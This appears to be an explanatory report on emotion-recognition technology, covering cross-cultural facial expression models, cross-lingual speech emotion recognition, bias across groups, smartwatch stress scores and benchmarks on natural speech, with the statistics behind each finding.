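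Most of the failure came from intensity. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in the North American and European recordings than in the Japanese ones. The researchers therefore rescaled each facial measurement within each country, subtracting the country's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

rescaled score = (score − country mean) / country standard deviation

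Rescaling alone raised the American model's correlation on Japanese viewers from 0.01 to 0.67, and the Japanese model's correlation on American viewers from 0.54 to 0.61. Before rescaling, a model from the other country explained 16% of the variance that a local model could explain, and afterwards 81%. Rescaling made almost no difference among the United States, Canada and the European countries.

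The researchers take this as evidence that expressions mean the same thing in different cultures, but that cultures differ in how strongly people show them. This seems right for the countries they studied, but the Japanese sample had 61 people, and every country in the main comparisons was industrialised and online. The correlations also describe average reactions to a video. Predicting the average feeling from a single face gave only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

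A detector with a fixed threshold would make very different errors in the United States and Japan. Suppose amusement scores follow a bell curve with the same average in both countries, but a spread 1.6 times as large in the United States. If a developer sets the threshold one standard deviation above the American average, the software would flag about 16% of American recordings and about 5% of Japanese ones, wrongly suggesting that Japanese users are less amused.

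### Judging members of one's own group

People, too, are better at judging expressions by members of their own culture, according to a 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants. The figures Barrett and colleagues give for six emotions average 79% agreement with the expected label within a culture and 68% across cultures. The gap was smaller for happiness (93% and 88%). Nearly all of the studies used posed faces and fixed lists of labels, so the gap is more informative than the percentages themselves.

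This affects software through the people who label its training data. If labellers from one country misjudge a tenth more of the expressions from another country than of those from their own, a classifier that copies their labels perfectly will repeat the mistakes, and a test scored against the same labellers will not detect them. The facial expression models above were trained on labels from English speakers in India, who were also judging YouTube clips from elsewhere. Hiring labellers from the population that will use the product is the remedy.

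### Speech models in an unfamiliar language

Developers have much more emotional speech in English than in most other languages, so they often train models on English and hope the models transfer. Whether they do depends on what the models predict. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained a model on 104 hours of English podcasts and tested it on similar recordings in Taiwanese Mandarin. Listeners had rated both collections for activation, valence and dominance, so the scores measure how closely the model's predictions match the emotion listeners perceived.

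In preliminary tests, the English model generally scored only 0.05 to 0.1 below a model trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin. After further training on ten hours of Mandarin, the English model reached a CCC of 0.55 for activation, matching the Mandarin model. For valence, or how pleasant the speaker's feelings were, it needed 20 hours to match the Mandarin model, and both reached only 0.27. The change of language lowered scores less than the difficulty of judging valence in Mandarin, which also limited the Mandarin model.

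Even a ten-hour dataset of 4,873 clips, each rated by three to five people, required roughly 15,000 to 24,000 judgements. A large company can easily pay for this in Mandarin, but it may not bother for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers.

Some methods need no examples from the new language. Mi, Ma and Toda (2026), in *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested models on four emotions (happy, angry, sad and neutral) in languages left out of the training data. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over three starting languages for each test.

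| Training data | Tested on German | Tested on French | Tested on Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other language | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Four other languages | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four other languages, with the new method | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The test language itself | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Adding languages helped a lot. The new method helped further by training the model to group clips with the same emotion, especially clips from different languages, and to ignore cues to who was speaking. Results for Mandarin were still much worse. *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (Wei, Aneja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for models that detect which words a speaker stresses: those trained on one language did worse on distant languages, and training on several made them more robust.

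The high scores in the table are largely due to the German, French and Mandarin clips being performances, in which speakers were trying to make the emotion clear. The German test also had only 38 clips, and a system is unlikely to score 0.93 on calls to a German call centre. The podcast results are a better guide to ordinary speech.

People also seem to recognize emotion in a foreign language better than untuned software does. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) played Mandarin, German and English clips to six Mandarin speakers who had never learned German and six German speakers who had never learned Mandarin. The listeners did better than the models across languages, although extra training brought the models close to the level of native speakers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only twelve listeners and used mostly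 acted speech.

Their measurements also show why a simple rule about pitch fails. Happy speech had the highest average pitch in the Mandarin recordings, while angry speech had the highest in the German and English ones. In English, though, the differences in average pitch between emotions were small enough to be due to chance.

### Groups within one society

In Geng and colleagues' analysis, average pitch also varied much more with gender than with emotion. Across the three languages, anger raised a speaker's average pitch by about 4.8 semitones compared with neutral speech, and happiness raised it by 4.6. Emotion accounted for only about 8% of the variation in average pitch. Gender and language accounted for 86% of the remaining variation, and nearly all of that was due to gender. A system that relied on raw pitch would rate a calm woman as more agitated than many angry men. The German recordings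 came from one male actor, so the exact split between gender and language is uncertain, but the difference between women's and men's average pitch is larger than the increase caused by anger.

Developers can correct for this, and modern networks may learn to do so without being designed to. Reporting errors separately for each group would show whether the correction works. Neither Halmai and Gosztolya nor Mi and colleagues report errors by speakers' sex, age or accent, and an average can conceal a large gap. For example, if a system misses 10% of distressed callers in a group that makes up 90% of calls and 40% in the remaining group, it misses 13% overall, which sounds acceptable.

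An accent changes rhythm and pitch less than a new language does, so the cross-language results probably overstate how much an accent reduces accuracy. They still suggest that an unfamiliar accent should affect estimates of activation less than estimates of valence. One response is to build models for a region's own speakers, such as Singapore's *MERaLiON-SER* (2025), a speech emotion model for English and Southeast Asian languages.

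Skin colour can cause errors in both detection and labelling. The software may detect movements less accurately on darker or poorly lit faces, and labellers may assign a more hostile emotion to the same movement on some faces than on others. Cowen and colleagues checked the annotations in their webcam study for labelling bias and report none by racial group. That is reassuring about one dataset, but employees of Hume AI and Google did much of the work, and the result does not carry over to other products. An independent audit would have to compare detections and labels for the same movements on faces of different colours.

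Age has received less attention in these studies than culture. In the webcam study, the English-language participants averaged 32 years old and the Japanese participants 38. Wrinkles, weaker muscles and a rougher voice could all affect a detector, so results from people in their thirties are a poor basis for monitoring care home residents. Barrett and colleagues also found no support for the idea that infants and toddlers make the expected faces for particular emotions.

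### Atypical faces and voices

Studies of people born blind give some idea of how a disability can affect expression. Barrett and colleagues draw on a review of 21 of these studies, including 13 published since 1980 that used formal coding of facial movements. Blind and sighted people moved their faces in similar ways when they felt an emotion, and neither group reliably made the facial configurations expected for that emotion. But sighted people came closer to the standard face when asked to pose an emotion, so software trained on posed pictures would suit them better. Blind people also make unusual head and eye movements to hear objects and echoes, which a detector might misclassify as expressions.

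Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes the voice quieter and more monotonous, whatever the person feels. The earlier calculation about Japanese and American recordings also applies here, with a larger effect. If a man's expressions shrink to half their former strength, a threshold that used to detect one in six of his smiles will detect about one in forty. A system might also label his still face as sad or bored. This is worse than a random error because it would recur whenever he used the product, and a carer who relied on the label could be misled for months.

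Autistic people may use unusual intonation or facial expressions, which observers who are not autistic can misread. If these observers label the training data, their mistakes would become part of it. Much autism research addresses the reverse problem, teaching autistic people to recognise standard emotional faces. Barrett and colleagues report that this training transfers poorly to everyday life. One likely reason is that everyday faces seldom look like the ones in the lessons.

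Detectors are hard to evaluate on people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying their feelings. Their faces and voices may be ordinary, but their self-reports are less dependable, so there is no good label to test the software against. If a detector classifies a user as stressed and the user disagrees, either could be right. The error rate for this group, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the detector is.

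### What personal calibration could add

One response to all these differences is for a system to record each person's usual range of expression or pitch and look for departures from it. The calculation is the same as the country correction, but it uses the person's own mean and standard deviation instead of the country's.

The evidence that calibrating to each user would help is promising but indirect. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's facial expressions with their own reports of their feelings, they found that 70% of what an expression explained about a person's feelings was specific to that person and would not show up in anyone else's reaction to the same video, so there is personal information for a calibrated system to use. A simple adjustment for intensity produced the jump from 0.01 to 0.67, but that was for countries and average reactions, and the gain for one user at one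 moment is likely to be much smaller. In Mi and colleagues' experiments, training the model to ignore who was speaking raised the macro-F1 by about 0.02, which roughly indicates how much differences between voices reduce performance once a model is well trained on acted speech.

Calibration corrects for differences in how strongly people express emotions, but not in what their expressions mean. If a person scowls when concentrating, knowing how strongly they usually scowl does not reveal whether today's scowl is anger. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the person felt on many occasions, which means asking them.

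The simplest way to calibrate a system to one user needs no self-reports. The relative error in an estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2n) for n independent recordings, so an estimate is typically off by about 16% with 20 recordings and 5% with 200. Recordings from one afternoon are not independent, so the system needs days or weeks of ordinary use. Learning what each expression means for the user is much more demanding, and few customers would do the work to set up a voice assistant. The Japanese participants in the webcam study rated an average of 274 video clips each, more than half an hour of footage, and the researchers still had to pool their data.

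The timing of calibration also matters. If someone is depressed or frightened throughout the first month, the system will record that state as normal and may flag the recovery as abnormal. A mixed approach would start from the average for similar people and move towards the personal baseline as recordings accumulate, but it would need data on the user's country, sex, age and perhaps diagnosis.

Calibrating a detector to an individual reduces privacy because the system has to keep a profile of how that person looks or sounds over time, whereas an uncalibrated detector can process a recording and delete it. The profile could reveal much more than mood. For example, a voice that becomes steadily quieter and flatter could be an early sign of Parkinson's disease, and the company would hold this information whether or not the user had asked about it. Keeping the profile on the user's device would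 reduce the risk, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether calibration works equally well for everyone. Heart rate and skin signals raise the same problem because they also vary greatly between people.

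## Heart rate and skin signals: from laboratory tests to smartwatch stress scores

Researchers have hoped that bodily signals would measure feelings more objectively than faces or questionnaires do, because people can pose a smile but few can change their heart rate at will. Companies now collect such signals through smartwatches, which about 455 million people used in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* Many of these watches turn the wearer's pulse into a stress score.

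### What the sensors measure

The autonomic nervous system runs the heart, lungs, blood vessels and sweat glands without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body to spend energy, and its parasympathetic branch helps the body rest and recover. Sensors pick up the effects of this activity on the heart, skin and breathing.

Heart rate can rise because of more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or both. Heart rate variability is how much the time between beats changes. The heart normally speeds up a little when a person breathes in and slows when they breathe out. The parasympathetic branch produces most of this change, so variability tends to fall when that branch is less active. Variability also changes when a person simply breathes faster or slower.

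Skin conductance is how easily a small electrical current passes across the skin, usually measured on the hand. Sweat makes skin conduct better, even when there is too little sweat to feel. Researchers track the general level and the brief rises, called skin conductance responses, that follow a sudden noise or a troubling thought. A stretchy belt around the chest can record how fast and how deeply a person breathes.

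Running upstairs, hearing a threat and greeting a friend at the airport can all raise the pulse and make the palms sweat, because each leads the body to prepare for effort. Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden University, says that someone with a faster heartbeat could be afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused. According to Athletech News' *Smartwatch stress scores rarely match reality, researchers say*, Fried's watch flagged stress during a workout and again while Fried was excitedly catching up with a friend. A motion sensor can help a device ignore exercise, but it can't distinguish fear from excitement in a person who is sitting still.

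*Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010), a review of 134 publications, lists posture, room temperature, movement and mental effort among the other influences on these signals that are unrelated to emotion. In several experiments that Kreibig describes, eight to ten minutes of film clips or music changed people's mood but not their blood pressure, heart rate or skin conductance. Kreibig distinguishes moods from emotions, which usually affect the body for seconds or a few minutes. A sensor may therefore miss a low mood that lasts all afternoon, though a care service would most want to know about that state.

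### What 202 laboratory studies found

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults, with more than 8,000 participants in total. In each study, researchers measured people at rest, provoked an emotion with something like a film clip, an imagined scene or harassment during a task, and measured them again. The meta-analysis covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, with neutral material for comparison.

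For each bodily measure, the researchers calculated the change from rest in standard deviations:

d = (average during the emotion − average at rest) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The averages for three of the measures were:

| State provoked | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
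| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 | Too few studies |
| Neutral material | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

The body responds to emotion. Of the 35 combinations of emotion and measure with enough data, 22 showed a reliable change from rest. But the changes look similar across emotions. Skin conductance responses rose by about half a standard deviation for all five emotions, so they help tell an emotional moment from a neutral one but not anger from happiness. Heart rate rose almost equally in anger and fear. Breathing sped up most in anger, but that figure comes from only 109 people, and its margin of error overlaps with fear's.

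Results also varied widely within each emotion. During fear, heart rate rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in one study of 27 people but fell slightly in another of 39. Some variation is inevitable because small samples give noisy results. But Siegel and colleagues estimated that 83% of the variation between heart rate results for fear, and 65% for anger, was more than sampling noise could explain.

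The method used to provoke the emotion did not explain this variation, and the make-up of the samples explained only about 4% of it for fear and none for the other emotions. During fear, heart rate hardly changed in studies of students but rose a lot in studies of other members of the public. The true effects may be smaller still, because studies with weaker results may have gone unpublished. When the researchers assumed that journals strongly favoured clear results, the estimated average change fell by 44% for happiness and by 53% for sadness.

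A pattern across several measures might still identify an emotion when no single measure does. To check, the researchers trained a classifier on 241 cases, each the average result for one emotion in one study, and tested it on cases it had not seen. Its accuracy was 31.5%. Random guessing among the six categories would give about 17%, but always answering "anger" would give 31.1%, because 75 of the 241 cases were anger.

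The classifier found 46 of the 75 anger cases, a sensitivity of 61%, but it also labelled 43 other cases as anger, so its positive predictive value for anger was 52%. It correctly identified only 4 of the 37 fear cases.

Most studies had recorded only a few bodily measures, so more than half the values were missing, and the researchers filled them in with the kind of algorithm that predicts which films a customer will like. Better data might have raised the score. But each case was an average over a group of people, which made the test easier by removing much of the noise in a single person's reading.

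Barrett, one of the meta-analysis's senior authors, proposed the theory of constructed emotion, which predicts this kind of result. Under the theory, the body prepares for whatever action the situation calls for, so a person who freezes in anger and one who shouts in anger should have different heart rates. The meta-analysis shows that bodily responses vary a lot. It can't show that the situation causes the variation, because few of the studies recorded the situation in enough detail.

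### The case for emotion-specific patterns

Kreibig reached a more optimistic conclusion from many of the same kinds of experiments, arguing that earlier reviewers had treated different emotions as one. Disgust at contamination, such as spoiled food, raises heart rate, while disgust at an injured body lowers it, so averaging the two produces almost no change. That might explain the 0.07 for disgust in the table above. Sadness raises heart rate when people cry and lowers it when they don't. Fear usually raises heart rate but lowers it when the threat is very close.

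The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler argues, in a version of the evolutionary case for basic emotions, that goals such as escaping and attacking each need their own bodily preparation. Anger and fear are the best test of this because both are unpleasant, high-arousal states. Kreibig found that they look similar on many measures, but that total peripheral resistance (how strongly the blood vessels resist blood flow) rises in anger and falls in fear. Fear was the only emotion in the review in which it fell.

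Kreibig accepts that heart rate and skin conductance alone are weak evidence, and calls them convenience measures. Twenty-three of the publications in the review used no other measures. Kreibig thinks that to see a pattern, researchers need many measures at once, including some that separate sympathetic from parasympathetic effects on the heart.

Siegel and colleagues object mainly to Kreibig's method. Kreibig recorded whether each measure rose or fell, but not by how much, and took the most common direction as the pattern for that emotion. This gives a small study as much weight as a large one. The review also did not directly test whether the emotions differed from each other. And if disgust splits into subtypes with opposite heart responses, it is unclear whether these are two emotions, each with its own pattern, or one emotion whose pattern varies with the situation.

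The objection to the method is a good one, but the meta-analysis does not settle whether bodily responses distinguish anger from fear. It included eight results on total peripheral resistance in anger, with an average rise of 0.74, but only one in fear, so it left the most promising difference between the two emotions untested.

This matters less for products than for theory, because measuring total peripheral resistance takes chest electrodes and a blood pressure reading, and a wristwatch provides neither. If Kreibig is right about the subtypes, a slowing heart could mean disgust, contentment or extreme danger, so a watch's software would also need information about what was happening around the wearer to interpret the pulse.

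### Heart changes in ordinary life

Some defenders of emotion-specific patterns argue that laboratory provocations are too weak. They say a film clip may upset people a little, but the distinct patterns should appear when people have real reasons to be angry or afraid. To test this, researchers have to record people's bodily signals during daily life and ask what they feel at the time, a method called experience sampling.

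In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) had participants wear chest electrodes and motion sensors for about 14 days, eight hours a day. A phone prompted them to describe their feelings in their own words whenever the time between heartbeats changed by more than about 167 milliseconds over eight seconds, provided they had not moved much or changed posture in the previous half minute. For someone with a resting pulse of 60 beats per minute, that could be a rise to about 72. A slowing heart could also trigger a prompt.

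The researchers then analysed each of 46 people separately. Software grouped the moments by how six measures of heart function had changed, without using the emotion words. This produced three to eight recurring patterns per person, with an average of just under five.

The patterns did not correspond consistently to the words participants used. One participant used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for moments in all four of their patterns. On average, a person used 37 different words, and each word appeared in two of their patterns. Ratings also varied within a single pattern. A person's ratings of how pleasant they felt typically spanned about 46 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of activation about 47.

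This is a better test than a film clip, and the result is evidence against the idea that a person's heart has one recognisable response for each emotion. It is weaker evidence about terror or rage, because the average moment was slightly pleasant and the study probably caught few extreme emotions. The method looked for natural groups in the heart data, and software trained to predict the emotion words might pick up weaker links that this grouping misses. Barrett and Quigley, who worked on this study, were also senior authors on the meta-analysis.

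### A smartwatch against 781 students

Most people's devices record much less than chest electrodes do. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students at Dutch universities and colleges a popular smartwatch, the Garmin VivoSmart 4, to wear for 85 days, and sent them four short surveys a day by phone. Students rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. The researchers had enough data to analyse tiredness for 781 students, stress for 730 and sleep for 709.

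The watch produces a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, based on heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. Garmin describes 0 to 25 as rest and 76 to 100 as high stress. The score comes from a proprietary formula by Firstbeat Technologies, which has not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. A second score, the "body battery", is supposed to show how much energy the wearer has left. The researchers averaged the readings from the 15 minutes before each survey and the 15 minutes after it.

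They mainly wanted to know whether a student's score was higher at moments when that student felt more stressed than usual. Comparing each person with themselves avoids a problem described earlier, that people differ in their normal pulse and in how they use rating scales. In simplified form, the model was:

watch score = student's usual score + slope × (stress rating − student's average rating) + effect of the time of day + error

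Each student could have a different slope. A positive slope means the watch score rises when the student feels more stressed. The table gives the average slopes. The last column is estimated from the average and spread of the slopes, assuming, as in the model, that they follow a bell curve.

| Student's rating | Watch measure | Average change per extra point on the rating | Standardised association | Students whose link runs backwards |
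|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 | About 35% |
| Tiredness | Body battery | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 | About 17% |
| Sleep quality | Hours asleep | 20 minutes longer | 0.26 | About 6% |

Reported stress had almost no link to the score. If a student went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed, the score would rise by about 3 points out of 100 on average. It rose by about 19 points between the morning and midday surveys, regardless of how the student felt. When the analysis left out time of day, average differences in reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

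Suppose that an app used the watch to guess whether a wearer was more or less stressed than usual. If both measures followed bell curves, the share of correct guesses would be

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. Using the standardised associations as correlations gives 51% for stress, 53% for tiredness and 58% for sleep. Coin tosses would give 50%. The real measures are lumpier than bell curves, so these are rough figures, but no reasonable correction would make the stress score useful for guessing how an average wearer feels at a given moment.

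For around a third of students, the stress score tended to fall when they felt more stressed. Most of these reversed relationships were weak, so the watch was usually uninformative for these students rather than strongly misleading. A new user has no way of knowing whether they are in this third. Age, gender and symptoms of depression did not predict how well the watch matched a student's reports. Season may have mattered, since the match for stress was weaker in the two groups of students who took part in summer, and the average link was zero in one of them. The researchers could only guess why.

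The choice of time window doesn't explain the result. Across 15 versions of the analysis, with windows from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after the survey, the average slope stayed between 0.17 and 0.67 points. Using the highest reading in the window instead of the average made the link only slightly stronger.

Sleep measurements matched users' own reports much better, perhaps because sleep is easier to define. A watch can detect that someone has lain still with a slow pulse for seven hours, and people who sleep longer usually feel that they slept better. But someone can sleep for nine hours and still wake up feeling terrible, and an earlier review suggests that Garmin watches may overestimate sleep.

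### Why the watch and the wearer disagree

The researchers suggest that the watch and the survey may measure different things. The watch responds to bodily arousal, which comes with pleasant excitement as well as worry. People asked whether they are stressed may think about a deadline or an argument, which can trouble them even when their pulse is normal. In a study of people who had just been vaccinated, heart rates and Garmin stress scores rose for some time, even among those who reported no side effects. The scores reflected a real change in the body, but these people would probably not have called it stress.

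Both measures also have flaws. The distribution of the watch scores has an odd break at 25, the top of the resting range, and about 57% of all scores fall at or below it. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may have designed the score to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. The survey used a single question, and students' answers averaged 2.4 out of 7. With so many answers near the bottom of the scale, a real link between the two measures would be harder to detect. The study also excluded students with moderate or severe depression, whose stress might vary more.

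These flaws could make a link look weaker than it is, but they probably can't explain why the link was ten times weaker for stress than for sleep, since students rated both on the same kind of scale and wore the same watch.

Siepe and colleagues caution that their results do not show the stress score to be useless or wrong. If it captures something that people do not notice or report, it could add information to a survey, for example in predicting later illness. That is plausible but would need its own test, and it would not justify the label "stress" on a watch face. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, though they ran many alternative versions of the analysis, which gives some protection against chance findings.

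### Real links that are too weak to use on one person

Studies with larger samples have found links between stress and the body. WHOOP (2025), which sells wearable trackers, announced "compelling links" between mental health and its data after its researchers combined more than 300,000 monthly surveys from over 170,000 members with 7.9 million days of recordings. In the published paper, Presby and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest association in comparisons between members was 0.09 (standardised), with members who reported more stress having slightly higher resting heart rates. When the researchers compared members with themselves over time, the strongest association was −0.04, between symptoms of depression and a measure of physical activity.

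These links are almost certainly real. With 170,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce an association larger than about 0.005. But an association of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. By the formula above, guessing from resting heart rate whether a member is more stressed than average would be right about 53% of the time. The finding could help researchers study how stress affects a population, particularly because higher reported stress came before higher resting heart rates and lower heart rate variability, but it is of little use to a company that wants to know how one customer feels today.

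The WHOOP surveys asked about mental health once a month, while the students described a single moment. The associations in the WHOOP data were still tiny, even though short-term noise in bodily measures should average out over a month. Small studies have had similar results. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) followed 39 people for three months and reported a disconnect between their overnight heart rate variability and their daily reports of stress, mood and energy.

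### From the laboratory to a new user's wrist

Developers often train stress detectors on laboratory recordings. In a typical experiment, volunteers rest and then do mental arithmetic against the clock or in front of a critical audience. The developers label all readings from the rest period as calm and all readings from the test as stress. Because these labels reflect how volunteers were meant to feel, a detector can score well by recognising the physical signs of doing arithmetic aloud, whether or not each volunteer felt stressed.

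In daily life, people climb stairs, drink coffee, argue, laugh and catch colds, and the resting periods in the training data include none of this. Stress is also less common than in an experiment that devotes half its time to provoking it. If a detector keeps a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, its positive predictive value (the share of its stress detections that are correct) falls from 90% in such an experiment to 50% when the wearer is stressed in only 10% of waking moments.

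Performance would probably be worse in practice. If sensitivity and specificity both fell to 70%, about 21% of flags would be right. A watch that takes a reading every three minutes for 16 waking hours takes 320 readings a day. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 22 of the 32 readings taken under stress and wrongly flag about 86 of the other 288. These numbers are only an illustration, and they may be generous, because a detector with 70% sensitivity and specificity would track reported stress far better than the Garmin score did in the student data.

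Accuracy drops again when a detector is used on a person who was not in its training data. If a developer splits each volunteer's recordings between training and testing, the software can learn what that volunteer's pulse looks like at rest, information it would not have about a customer. A fair test keeps all of a person's recordings out of training, and a stricter one keeps out whole experiments. Siegel and colleagues describe two earlier teams that used the same methods, with music and film clips, and each trained software that could tell emotions apart within its own experiment. But the bodily patterns that identified each emotion in one experiment did not match those in the other. High accuracy in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in another, let alone in everyday life.

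Calibrating to each user would address some of this, and learning a person's normal pulse is the easy part. Learning whether that person's stress score rises or falls with stress takes much longer, because the signal is so faint. The number of survey answers needed to be fairly confident of the direction of a user's slope is roughly

n = [2 × unexplained variation in the watch measure / (slope × variation in the user's ratings)]²

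where both kinds of variation are standard deviations. Using the averages from the student study, a typical user would need about 44 mornings of answers for sleep and about 370 answers for tiredness, or three months at four a day. For stress the figure is about 5,600 answers, which would take nearly four years. The formula treats each answer as independent, and answers a few hours apart are not, so the true numbers are probably higher. An assistant that adjusts its tone or its care to a smartwatch stress score would be acting on a link that it could not have checked for that user.

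## Emotion in natural speech: agreement with listeners and with speakers

A voice gives software more information than a pulse does, because it carries words as well as sound, and people judge each other's feelings from it every day. Researchers usually test speech emotion software against listeners' judgements of how a speaker feels. A few have also asked the speakers how they felt, and the software agrees with the speakers much less than with the listeners.

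### How a speech emotion recogniser works

Most current systems consist of an encoder and a head. Developers first train the encoder, a large neural network, on huge amounts of speech without emotion labels. For example, WavLM learns by filling in hidden stretches of recordings, and Whisper learns to transcribe. The encoder turns each fraction of a second into a long list of numbers that reflects pitch, voice quality, speech sounds and much else. The software then averages these lists over the clip, sometimes giving more weight to the most informative moments.

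The head is a much smaller network that turns the averaged list into a prediction. A classification head outputs a probability for each emotion in a fixed set, and a regression head outputs a number on a scale, such as 5.2 out of 7 for activation. Developers train the head on clips that people have labelled, and often adjust part of the encoder at the same time. Labelled emotional speech is scarce, but the encoder already represents voices well, so training only needs to teach the system how voices relate to emotions. Many systems also transcribe the clip, pass the words through a language model and give the head the language model's output along with the averaged list.

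Much of the recent work uses a collection of podcast clips that Busso, Lotfian and colleagues built over ten years and describe in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025). It has 267,905 clips from more than 3,600 speakers, about 409 hours of speech. Each clip lasts between 2.75 and 11 seconds and has one speaker, no music and little noise, so the audio is cleaner than that of most phone calls. Most podcast speech is neutral, so the researchers used existing emotion software to pick out clips that were likely to be emotional. At least five people then listened to each clip and labeled the emotion they perceived. They chose one main emotion from a list of eight or wrote in their own, ticked any others they heard, and rated valence, activation and dominance from 1 to 7.

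### Listeners who disagree

Some of the disagreement in crowdsourced labels comes from bad work. In 2021 Busso and colleagues noticed that workers were taking new tasks the moment they appeared and that some were labelling every clip in a batch "happy", which suggested bots. The team switched to student listeners, tested and trained them, and sent them weekly feedback. It also removed 44,968 ratings by 430 crowd workers and had students relabel the affected clips.

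Considerable disagreement remained. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when listeners always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Across the whole collection, kappa for the main emotion was 0.41. If chance alone would make two listeners agree on 20% of clips, this means they agreed on about 53%. For 48,180 clips, or 18%, no single emotion received the most votes.

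Agreement was lower still on ordinary speech. Busso and colleagues built one test set from 117 podcasts without using software to pick out emotional clips, and kappa for that set was 0.29. This set is probably the closest to what a voice assistant would hear, and listeners most often labeled its clips neutral.

Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, measured how divided the listeners were on each clip and compared this with how well software did. Their measure was normalised entropy:

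entropy = −(sum over the nine labels of p × log p) / log 9

where p is the share of votes for a label. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when votes spread evenly over all nine labels, including "other". The median clip in the main test set scored 0.45, which is about as mixed as a vote of three to one to one. One of their models reached a macro-F1 of 0.34 on clips with low disagreement, 0.27 on those in the middle and 0.18 on the most disputed.

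The low score on disputed clips is partly due to how researchers calculate it. If two listeners hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears disgust, no answer is clearly right. Developers therefore increasingly train on the shares of votes instead of the most common label. In the experiments reported in *MEDUSA*, replacing vote shares with single labels lowered F1 by about 8% on average. Omidi and Hansen found that training on vote shares hardly changed their model's macro-F1 (0.29 either way), but brought its probabilities much closer to how listeners had voted. For a product, "60% anger, 20% disgust, 20% neutral" may be more useful than "anger", provided that the next step uses the percentages.

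### Why acted speech gives higher scores

Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, compared results on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Actors or volunteers performed the emotions in 28 of them, and the other seven came from sources such as podcasts, talk shows and television. After further training on each collection, the speech model Qwen2-Audio averaged a macro-F1 of 0.66 on the performed speech and 0.40 on the rest. It scored 0.999 on one English collection of performed speech.

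The gap has several causes. An actor asked to sound angry tries to make the anger obvious, while an angry person on a podcast may be trying to hide it. Most performed collections label each clip with the emotion the actor was told to perform, so even a clip that sounds ambiguous has one definite label. Performed collections can also have the same number of clips for each emotion, and some use only a few emotions. Zhang and colleagues used just four for IEMOCAP, the collection of acted English conversations in which speakers later rated themselves.

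Many performed collections also have few speakers. Three of the 28 have only one or two, so the same voices appear in training and testing, and a system can score well by learning how those people sound when sad. The models may also have already been trained on the recordings. The published training data of Audio Flamingo 3, another model in the comparison, includes IEMOCAP.

The IEMOCAP collection has no official division into training and test clips, so research teams make their own. Mainly for this reason, about 81% of papers using IEMOCAP report results that others cannot reproduce, according to an earlier finding that *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites.

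However, scores on five of the performed collections stayed below 0.40 even after training, and all five have fewer than 1,500 clips. A high score on a performed collection mainly shows that a model has learned how those speakers perform emotions, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on customers' calls.

### The 2025 challenge on podcast speech

The best public test on natural speech so far was a contest at the Interspeech 2025 conference, in which 93 research teams took part (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). The organisers used 3,200 podcast clips, 400 for each of eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. They kept the labels secret and had teams submit predictions through a website, which made it hard to tune a system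 to the test. No speaker identified in the training data appeared in the test.

The winner, MEDUSA, reached a macro-F1 of 0.432 and was right on 43% of clips, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It combined fourteen models using a further layer that learned how much weight to give each one. The organisers' starting system scored 0.33. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, by Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, reports that the top team in a similar 2024 contest scored about 0.35. Scores clearly improved in a year, but Feng and colleagues got above 0.40 with a single system, and the other thirteen models in the winning entry added only a few points.

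The organisers left out clips that had no most common label, which made the test easier than real use in one way. Even so, the best system seems to have done worse than a typical listener. Kappa among listeners on this test set was 0.51, so two listeners picked the same emotion more than half the time.

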